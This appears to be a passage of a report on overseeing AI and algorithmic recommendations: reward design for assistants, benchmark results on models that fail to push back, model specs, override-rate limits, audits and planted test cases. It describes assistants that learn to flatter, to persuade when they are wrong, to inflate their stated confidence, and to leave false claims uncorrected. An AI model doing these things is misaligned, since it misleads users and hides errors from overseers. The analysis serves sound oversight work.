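Rewarding an assistant for high ratings encourages it to agree with users. A company could encourage it to explain the problem instead by rewarding the accuracy of the user's final decision. Rewarding the assistant whenever users follow its recommendations would teach it to be persuasive even when it is wrong.

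Rewarding the assistant when the user's final decision is right could also teach it to exaggerate its confidence, because people often give an AI's advice too little weight. If it is 80 percent sure of an answer but reports 99 percent, more users will accept the answer, and most of them will be better off. But users could no longer tell its strong recommendations from its weak ones.

So the developer also needs to reward honest confidence. The Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts, does this with a penalty:

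penalty = (stated confidence − outcome)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the assistant's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An assistant that is right 80 percent of the time gets an average penalty of 0.16 if it reports 80 percent confidence and about 0.20 if it reports 99 percent. It minimizes its average penalty by reporting its true chance of being right.

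The developer also has to know which final decisions were right. Exam-style cases have known answers, but the user and the assistant usually get the same information, so an assistant trained only on such cases might learn that users have little to add. To avoid this, the developer could give some users a relevant fact that the assistant lacks and reward the assistant for finding it out. Those users could be paid participants or other AI models, although a simulated user may react differently from a real one to an invitation to disagree.

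### A method for deciding when to ask people

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's method goes further and asks which decisions should go to a person at all. It doesn't need a theory of how people think, only a measurement of how well they decide when they see the AI's estimate. For fact-checking, it works roughly like this:

1. Adjust the AI's output until its probabilities are calibrated, so that about 70 percent of the claims it rates as 70 percent likely to be true are true.
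2. Show people a sample of claims with these probabilities, and record their verdicts.
3. For each probability, calculate how often people reach the right verdict.
4. Compare this with how often the AI would be right by itself. At 70 percent, it would say "true" and be right 70 percent of the time. At 10 percent, it would say "false" and be right 90 percent of the time.
5. Let the AI decide where it does better alone, and give the remaining claims to people.
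6. Use the results from step 3 to predict what would happen if people saw less precise probabilities, and keep whichever display works best.

With invented results, steps 3 to 5 might look like this:

| AI's probability that the claim is true | AI alone is right | People who see the probability are right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 66% | Person |
| 70% | 70% | 74% | Person |
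| 90% | 90% | 86% | AI |
| 99% | 99% | 94% | AI |

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and to give people the uncertain cases along with the AI's exact prediction. Their method also correctly predicted how well people would do under policies that hadn't yet been tried.

But once the AI was handling the confident cases, showing people its predictions on the uncertain ones added almost nothing. This suggests that who handles each case can matter more than how the assistant words its advice. Where the law or good practice requires a person to make every decision, as it may in bail or hospital care, an organisation can't automate the confident cases. It could still use step 4 to find the cases where people improve on the AI, and have the assistant invite disagreement on those.

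The result may also apply only to work like fact-checking, where the person and the AI can usually look up the same things. A supplier who talks to customers every week, or a social worker who visits families, has more to add. An organisation would need to repeat the measurements with its own staff, and again whenever the AI improved enough to change step 4.

### Assistants that don't push back

Inviting disagreement is only useful if the assistant can also hold its position when the user is wrong. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 AI models on whether they support people's ability to direct their own lives. They ran 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours, and another AI model marked the answers. These three behaviours bear most directly on disagreement:

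| Behaviour | Simulated user | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long message | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Wants the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |

Most models usually neither repeated the user's false statement nor flagged it as false. A user could easily take this silence for agreement. When users asked for a life decision, the models typically hesitated, then recommended something anyway.

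The newest models in the test, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 62 to 81 percent on clarifying questions, while 12 older models scored below 10 percent. Even those newest models are now outdated. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67 percent, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit. An organisation that relies on an assistant to ask questions should test it with the organisation's own instructions in place, and again after each update.

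Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating their scores as a target. They tested single replies, not long conversations, and didn't measure whether users made better decisions. The marking is also debatable, since individual human markers agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI marker agreed with the human average at 0.58. Deferring a decision to the user isn't always best for them. They may do better with a clear recommendation, the reasons for it and an honest statement of doubt.

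In a workplace, an assistant that defers to users' objections can also hide overrides. Suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations and users object to 100, of which 30 were wrong and 70 were right. If the assistant changes its recommendation to match the user every time, the organisation corrects 30 errors and introduces 70, assuming that each objection to a wrong recommendation leads to the right decision. Every final decision then matches the assistant's latest recommendation, so the recorded override rate is zero. To count overrides accurately, the organisation has to record the assistant's first recommendation as well as its last.

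Training an assistant never to change its recommendation would waste the private information that makes overrides worthwhile. The assistant should change its recommendation when the user supplies a relevant new fact, but not because the user repeats an objection or sounds annoyed. A developer could test this with pairs of conversations. In one, a user objects to a correct recommendation without giving evidence. In the other, a user objects to a wrong recommendation and mentions a fact the assistant lacked. If the assistant changes its recommendation in both conversations, or in neither, it isn't judging objections by the evidence behind them.

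### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version built around five values, including human agency as well as honesty and transparency. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them, the model should be truthful about what it is unsure of and strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. It may take a particular perspective if a user explicitly asks, but shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

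*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage in which the Spec comes closest to inviting disagreement. The passage tells the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences. For example, if a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it later and help them reflect. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want "as a decision the user has already made".

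Mowshowitz sums up the approach as warning people when they are making a mistake but letting them make it. This protects the user's right to override the model, though it doesn't settle how often the model should encourage them to. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The formula for when to invite disagreement shows that such cases are difficult because the same question can help one user correct a mistake and lead another to make one.

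Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives similar guidance. Under it, Claude should express no more or less confidence than it has, be cautious about promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Users may still rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, so Claude needn't make someone work through a problem when they only want the answer. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action.

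Publishing a principle doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the company's own tests of how well they comply. But a model could comply perfectly and still worsen users' decisions if its honest doubts led them to reject too much good advice. A developer would have to measure what users decide after reading the model's answers to find out whether this happens.

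Developers can have an assistant invite more disagreement from some users than from others. Most of the Model Spec's rules are defaults that users and the businesses building on OpenAI's models can change. A housing office could tell its assistant to ask caseworkers about missing facts only when the assistant's confidence is low or a family would lose its home because of a mistake. The office could then test the instruction on half of its caseworkers and compare their correct and wrong overrides with those of the other half.

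## How to choose the two limits

An organisation can calculate a starting override band from the recommender's error rate, e, and the highest final error rate it will accept, t. To keep the final error rate at or below t, the override rate has to lie between e − t and e + t.

Suppose a housing office uses a tool that recommends granting or refusing support, and caseworkers make the final decisions. The tool is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and the office wants no more than 6 percent of final decisions to be wrong. The lower and upper limits on overrides are then 4 and 16 percent of recommendations.

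### Why the rate must lie in the band

A caseworker either overrides a wrong recommendation or accepts it, and accepting it produces a final error. The tool's errors therefore can't outnumber the overrides and final errors combined:

e ≤ override rate + final error rate

If the final error rate is at most t, the override rate must be at least e − t, where e is the tool's error rate. In 10,000 cases, the tool makes 1,000 errors and the target allows 600 final errors, so caseworkers have to make at least 400 overrides.

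The upper limit comes from the disagreements. When a caseworker overrides the tool, the two have given different answers about the same case, so at least one of them is wrong. Overrides therefore can't outnumber the tool's errors and the final errors combined:

override rate ≤ e + final error rate

The override rate can then be at most e + t. If caseworkers made 1,700 overrides, at most 1,000 could correct the tool's errors. At least 700 would be new errors, more than the target allows.

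This proof works for any number of possible decisions, as long as each case has only one right answer. If two slightly different loan amounts are both acceptable, an officer can replace a good recommendation with an equally good decision, and the upper limit no longer holds.

If the office's figure for e is right, an override rate outside the band proves that the office missed its target. The office can also miss its target with a rate inside the band. The two reviewers who each overrode 5.9 percent of recommendations would both be inside this band, but only one of them would meet the target.

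Here are the bands for some other values:

| Recommender's error rate (e) | Highest acceptable final error rate (t) | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1–3% |
| 2% | 2% | 0–4% |
| 10% | 5% | 5–15% |
| 30% | 10% | 20–40% |
| 93% | 5% | 88–98% |

The third row matches the prison standard, although nothing suggests that anyone calculated it this way. The standard would suit a form that is wrong about one time in ten, in a prison system trying to halve those errors. The last row is closer to the case of the medication alerts that doctors rightly dismissed.

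The second row has effectively no lower limit because the recommender already meets the target by itself. An organisation that sets a minimum override rate is therefore assuming that its recommender doesn't meet the target alone, and it should be able to show this.

### When mistakes have different costs

The band gives every error the same weight. To allow for some errors being more serious than others, an organisation can use the same break-even rule as for loans and medical warnings. If b is the gain from a correct override and c is the loss from a wrong one, overrides are worthwhile on average only when the share that are correct is greater than c / (b + c).

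Suppose the housing office estimates that wrongly refusing a family does £3,000 of harm, while supporting a family that doesn't qualify wastes £1,000. The share of overrides that must be correct then depends on what the tool recommended:

| | Tool recommended refusal | Tool recommended support |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a correct override | £3,000 | £1,000 |
| Loss from a wrong override | £1,000 | £3,000 |
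| Share that must be correct | More than 25% | More than 75% |
| Result of 100 overrides, 40 of them correct | £60,000 gain | £140,000 loss |

Caseworkers in the last row are equally accurate in both directions, but the office should welcome their overrides of refusals and restrict their overrides of support.

The gains must also cover the time caseworkers spend on recommendations they leave unchanged. If they read 2,000 recommended refusals to make those 100 overrides, reading each one must cost less than £30 for the office to gain overall.

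### Separate limits for different decisions

Because the costs differ, the office should set a band for each direction. Suppose that the tool recommends refusal in 2,000 cases and support in 8,000:

| | Recommended refusal | Recommended support | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Tool's error rate | 20% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Highest acceptable final error rate | 8% | 5.5% | 6% |
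| Band | 12–28% | 2–13% | 4–16% |

If caseworkers overrode 600 recommendations to support a family and no recommendations to refuse one, their overall rate would be 6 percent, well inside the band. But their override rate for refusals would be zero, which misses the target, and all 400 wrongly refused families would go without support.

Simple and complex cases may need separate bands too, because a change in the mix of cases can change the overall override rate even if caseworkers' behaviour stays the same. If caseworkers override 2 percent of simple cases and 20 percent of complex ones, their overall rate is 5.6 percent when a fifth of cases are complex and 9.2 percent when two-fifths are. Similarly, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* notes that override rates for one emergency department alert depended on the number of patients and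 how ill they were.

### Estimating the recommender's error rate

The office can't use the number of overrides to estimate e. If caseworkers accepted every recommendation, the office would conclude that the tool never made a mistake.

The office also can't rely only on the outcomes it sees, because its own decisions affect which ones it sees (the problem of selective labels). Suppose the office learns the right answer in 800 of 1,000 cases, and the tool was wrong in 60 of them. The other 200 are mostly families it refused and never heard from again. If the tool was right about all 200, e is 6 percent, and if it was wrong about all of them, e is 26 percent. Since e could be as high as 26 percent, only an override rate above 32 percent would prove that the office had missed a target of 6 percent.

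Experts can narrow this range by investigating some of the hidden cases. If they check a random 100 of the 200 and find that the tool was wrong about 20, it was probably wrong about 40 of the 200. That puts e at about 10 percent, give or take one percentage point. The office should then subtract t from the lowest plausible value of e and add t to the highest, which gives a band of 3 to 17 percent.

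Sometimes even experts can't tell from a file what would have happened, for example whether a refused borrower would have repaid. To find out, a lender can approve a random few of the applicants it would normally refuse, and a court can use the records of its most lenient judges, as one economics study of bail did.

### How much of a change is chance

An override rate also varies by luck. For a rate r measured over n cases, the usual 95 percent margin of error is approximately

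1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

If caseworkers override 6 percent of 400 cases, the margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points, so the 24 overrides the office records could reflect a long-run rate anywhere from 3.7 to 8.3 percent. At the same override rate, the margin is 4.7 points with 100 cases and 1.2 points with 1,600.

Limits for individual reviewers are unreliable over short periods. A caseworker with a long-run override rate of 6 percent who handles 50 cases a month has about a 19 percent chance of making no more than one override, which would put them below a 4 percent limit. In a team of 20 such people, a manager would have to question about four every month because of chance alone. It would be better to wait until each person had handled several hundred cases before comparing their rate with the limits.

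Factories use control charts to separate chance variation from real changes. An inspector plots the share of faulty items in each batch and investigates any batch whose share is more than three standard deviations from the long-run average. If people override an average of 6 percent of recommendations, in monthly batches of 400 cases, the same rule would set the limits at about 2.4 and 9.6 percent.

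A control chart detects a change in the override rate, even one that stays inside the band, such as a jump from 6 to 12 percent. But if staff have always overridden too much, their rate will look normal on the chart. There seem to be few, if any, published examples of organisations using control charts for override rates, so it is unclear how well they would work.

### Checking a sample of decisions again

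The office needs to check individual decisions to find out whether an override rate inside the band is good or bad. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases where people agreed with the system, to look for rubber-stamping. The UK's ICO expects organisations to document how they choose a sample, how large it is and how much error they will tolerate. It also wants them to be able to reverse decisions, for instance if they discover a rogue reviewer.

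The second reviewer should see the file without the tool's recommendation or the first caseworker's decision, since either could influence them. Suppose that caseworkers made 600 overrides in 10,000 cases, and second reviewers check 200 overrides and 400 acceptances, chosen at random:

| | Overrides | Acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 600 | 9,400 |
| Checked | 200 | 400 |
| Final decision wrong in the sample | 80 (40%) | 24 (6%) |
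| Estimated wrong decisions in all cases | 240 | 564 |

The office's estimated final error rate is 8 percent (240 + 564 = 804 cases). This misses the target, even though the 6 percent override rate is inside the band. If there are only two possible decisions, the same check gives an estimate of e. The tool was wrong in the 360 cases where an override was right and the 564 where an acceptance was wrong, or about 9.2 percent of the total.

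But the sample is too small to be sure. The margin of error on the 8 percent is about 2.2 points, so the true figure could be just under 6. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the acceptances, because each percentage point there represents 94 cases, compared with six among the overrides. Checking 1,600 acceptances instead of 400 would roughly halve the margin. An office that audits only its overrides would learn little about its overall error rate.

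Second reviewers make mistakes too. If 2 percent of acceptances are wrong, a sample of 400 contains eight errors. A second reviewer who finds all eight but also objects to 5 percent of the correct decisions will report about 28 errors. Someone else should therefore settle each disagreement before the office counts it as an error.

### Planting cases with known answers

An organisation can avoid arguments about the right answer by making up the cases, as airports have done for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of real passengers' bags. Many countries require airports to use these systems, partly to identify security officers who miss too many threats. In the United States, officers whose monthly performance falls below a standard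 must take extra training.

These officers examine images rather than recommendations, but the housing office could use the same method. It could add fictional applications to caseworkers' queues, some with right recommendations and some with wrong ones, and remove these applications before anyone receives a payment.

The results also give the office a more precise rate to expect. Suppose that caseworkers catch 70 percent of the planted errors and reject 2 percent of the planted good recommendations. With a tool that is wrong 10 percent of the time, they should override

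10% × 70% + 90% × 2% = 8.8%

of real recommendations, and 4.8 percent of their final decisions should be wrong. If their real override rate is only 5 percent, it is inside the band but well below what the test predicts. They may be less careful with real cases, or the planted errors may be easier to spot.

Planted cases can also make people more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10 percent of the real displays contained a T, and people tend to miss rare things. When the researchers added displays with a T and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the real displays, with hardly any extra false alarms.

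The benefit seemed to come from making the target feel more common, not from the feedback alone. When students had to look for both a T and an O, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. An office that planted only arithmetic errors might therefore make caseworkers better at finding those without helping them notice an outdated payslip. Finding letters is very different from reading an application, so the benefit for caseworkers could be larger or smaller.

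Planted cases also have to be convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that some airport images look unrealistic, which could let officers learn to recognise the tests instead of the threats. The ICO suggests a variation it calls mystery shopping, where the organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information. The organisation should leave all these tests out of the ordinary override rate, because the planted errors would push it up.

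### What happens when overrides have a price

If managers punish people for breaching a limit, people will change their decisions to avoid punishment. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model the consequences mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. For example, a judge who has both private information and a recommendation chooses whether to jail or release a defendant.

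Suppose that jailing a harmless person does 1 unit of harm and releasing someone who commits a crime does 4. The judge should release anyone whose chance of committing a crime is below

1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

Now suppose that the tool recommends jail, and the judge expects 5 extra units of blame if they release the person and it goes badly. The judge will release only people whose risk is below

1 / (1 + 4 + 5) = 10%

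A judge who has considered everything and puts a defendant's risk at 15 percent now keeps the defendant in jail. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if people otherwise share the organisation's aims and use their information well, penalties like this make them follow recommendations at least as often and never improve their decisions. In some cases, they would decide better without a recommendation.

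A strict cap on overrides can be worse than blaming the judge for bad outcomes, because it also discourages overrides that would turn out well. If the judge loses half a unit for any override of a jail recommendation, the threshold again falls from 20 to 10 percent. If the judge loses more than one unit, they will jail even a person they know to be harmless.

A minimum rate has the opposite effect. By the same arithmetic, a reward of half a unit for each override raises the judge's threshold to 30 percent, so the judge will release people whose risk is too high. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that efforts to prevent automation bias can lead people to discount an AI's output too much. The extra errors then harm the organisation and the people it makes decisions about.

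Paperwork also makes overriding more work. Spanish police, for example, must write an extra report to change a woman's risk level. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests asking for reasons whether people accept or override a recommendation, which would make accepting less of a shortcut.

Discouraging overrides can still help when people weigh mistakes differently from the organisation, as McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge. That may be true of the hiring managers who overruled a job test in favour of applicants who soon left. But sometimes the organisation's aims are the problem. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), describes a company that assesses claims for insurers. The company tells both the algorithm's designers and the human assessors not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. If both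 obey, the assessors may rarely override the algorithm because it is already as strict as they are. UnitedHealth's 1 percent target raised a similar concern.

A cap can also make an organisation choose the wrong recommender. In McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, 1,083 people played a game in which they decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. They knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. The researchers tried several ways of making recommendations:

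| Recommendations | Decisions that went against them | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.5% |
| Algorithm's best prediction for every applicant | 19.7% | 76.2% |
| Best prediction, but none for some uncertain types | 23.5% | 78.8% |
| Designed for the jobs where people needed help | 25.6% | 81.6% |
| Designed for those jobs, but none for some uncertain types | 28.2% | 80.1% |

All the engineers in the game were good hires, and participants knew it. The fourth algorithm therefore ignored engineers and gave the best advice about applicants to sales and communications jobs. Some of its advice about engineers was wrong as a result, but participants usually overrode that advice and benefited from the rest. A firm with a 20 percent cap would have rejected this algorithm and kept the one in the second row, which helped people least. Real managers rarely know so exactly where their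 judgement is reliable, so the advantage might be smaller outside a game.

### What to do after a breach

A breach of either limit should lead to an investigation, not an instruction to make more or fewer overrides. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has taken a similar view. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) quotes the ICO as saying that reviewers must be confident they won't be penalised for overriding an AI. The ICO also wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system, unless they can show that they have genuinely assessed its output.

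The housing office could investigate in this order:

1. Check the count. Someone may have changed the denominator, or included mandatory overrides.
2. Check whether chance or a different mix of cases could explain the result.
3. Have second reviewers examine a random sample of overrides and acceptances from the same period.
4. Choose a response based on what they find:

| Breach | Second reviewers find | Response |
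|---|---|---|
| Too few overrides | Acceptances are nearly all right | Lower the estimate of e and reset the band |
| Too few overrides | Many acceptances are wrong | Find out whether caseworkers lack time, information or the confidence to disagree |
| Too many overrides | Most overrides are right | Repair or withdraw the tool |
| Too many overrides | Most overrides are wrong | Show caseworkers their mistakes, and restrict the kinds of override that fail most often |

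If the first checks suggest that people are coming to harm, the office shouldn't wait for the rest before acting. The ICO suggests a fallback, such as manual decisions, while developers fix the system. Guidance from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, also calls for the ability to stop processing temporarily or permanently.

The office should also reset both limits whenever the tool changes. If a new version is wrong only 3 percent of the time, even caseworkers who make no mistakes would have to reject some good advice to reach the old lower limit of 4 percent.

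But an organisation can also lower its override rate by making a tool agree with its staff, as happened with the immigration tool that stopped recommending release. So before switching, the office should run both versions on the same cases, for which experts have already established the right answers, and compare their error rates.

### Sending only uncertain cases to people

An organisation can ask people to check only the cases where the recommender is unsure, as in the best policy from the fact-checking experiment. This changes the override rate the organisation should expect. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) studies a system that estimates the probability that the answer to each case is yes. The system says no when the probability is below one threshold and yes when it is above another, and people decide the cases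 in between.

If the probabilities are accurate and the system picks the likelier answer, its chance of error on a case with probability p is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest when p is 50 percent. If all errors count equally, people should therefore start with the cases closest to 50 percent.

Suppose the housing tool is confident about 8,000 of 10,000 cases and wrong in 200 of those 8,000. It is unsure about the other 2,000 and wrong in 800 of them. Perfect reviewers would remove 800 errors by checking the 2,000 uncertain cases, but only another 200 by checking the other 8,000. Muric and Minton find the same diminishing returns in simulations. They also applied the method to their company's record-matching system. They estimate that the system could score above 0.985 on F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, with people checking fewer than 3 percent of the pairs.

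The researchers had no correct answers to check against, so that estimate assumes the tool's probabilities are accurate. It also assumes that people never make mistakes, but cases that are hard for the tool may be hard for people too. The tool is right in 60 percent of the uncertain cases, so caseworkers who were also right in only 60 percent of them would do no better.

The office would need a new band for the cases that people see. Its 6 percent target allows 600 errors, and the automatic decisions already contain 200. Caseworkers can therefore leave at most 400 errors in their 2,000 cases, or 20 percent. The tool's error rate in those cases is 40 percent, so the new band is 20 to 60 percent. Under the old upper limit of 16 percent, even caseworkers who corrected every error and made none would appear to be overriding far too much.

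The office should still have people check a random sample of the cases where the tool is confident. Otherwise nobody would notice if it started getting those cases wrong, for example after a change in the housing rules.

The automatic decisions may also need extra legal safeguards. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who carefully considers a successful candidate but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. Only the first decision has meaningful human involvement. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* reports that, under the ICO's draft guidance, a decision counts as having human involvement only if someone assesses it, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. UK law allows organisations to make decisions without such involvement if they apply the safeguards for automated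 decisions.

If people have to make every decision, the tool can instead withhold its recommendation when its confidence is low. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) show that a well-designed option to withhold recommendations can lead to decisions at least as good as those the person or the algorithm would make alone. People can then use their private information in borderline cases without worrying about going against the tool.

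This lowers the expected override rate, whereas sending people only the uncertain cases raises it. The table compares the three arrangements for the same tool and the same 10,000 families:

| Arrangement | Recommendations that people can override | Wrong recommendations | Override rate of perfect caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review every recommendation | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| People see only the uncertain cases | 2,000 | 800 | 40% |
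| People decide everything, and the tool is silent when unsure | 8,000 | 200 | 2.5% |
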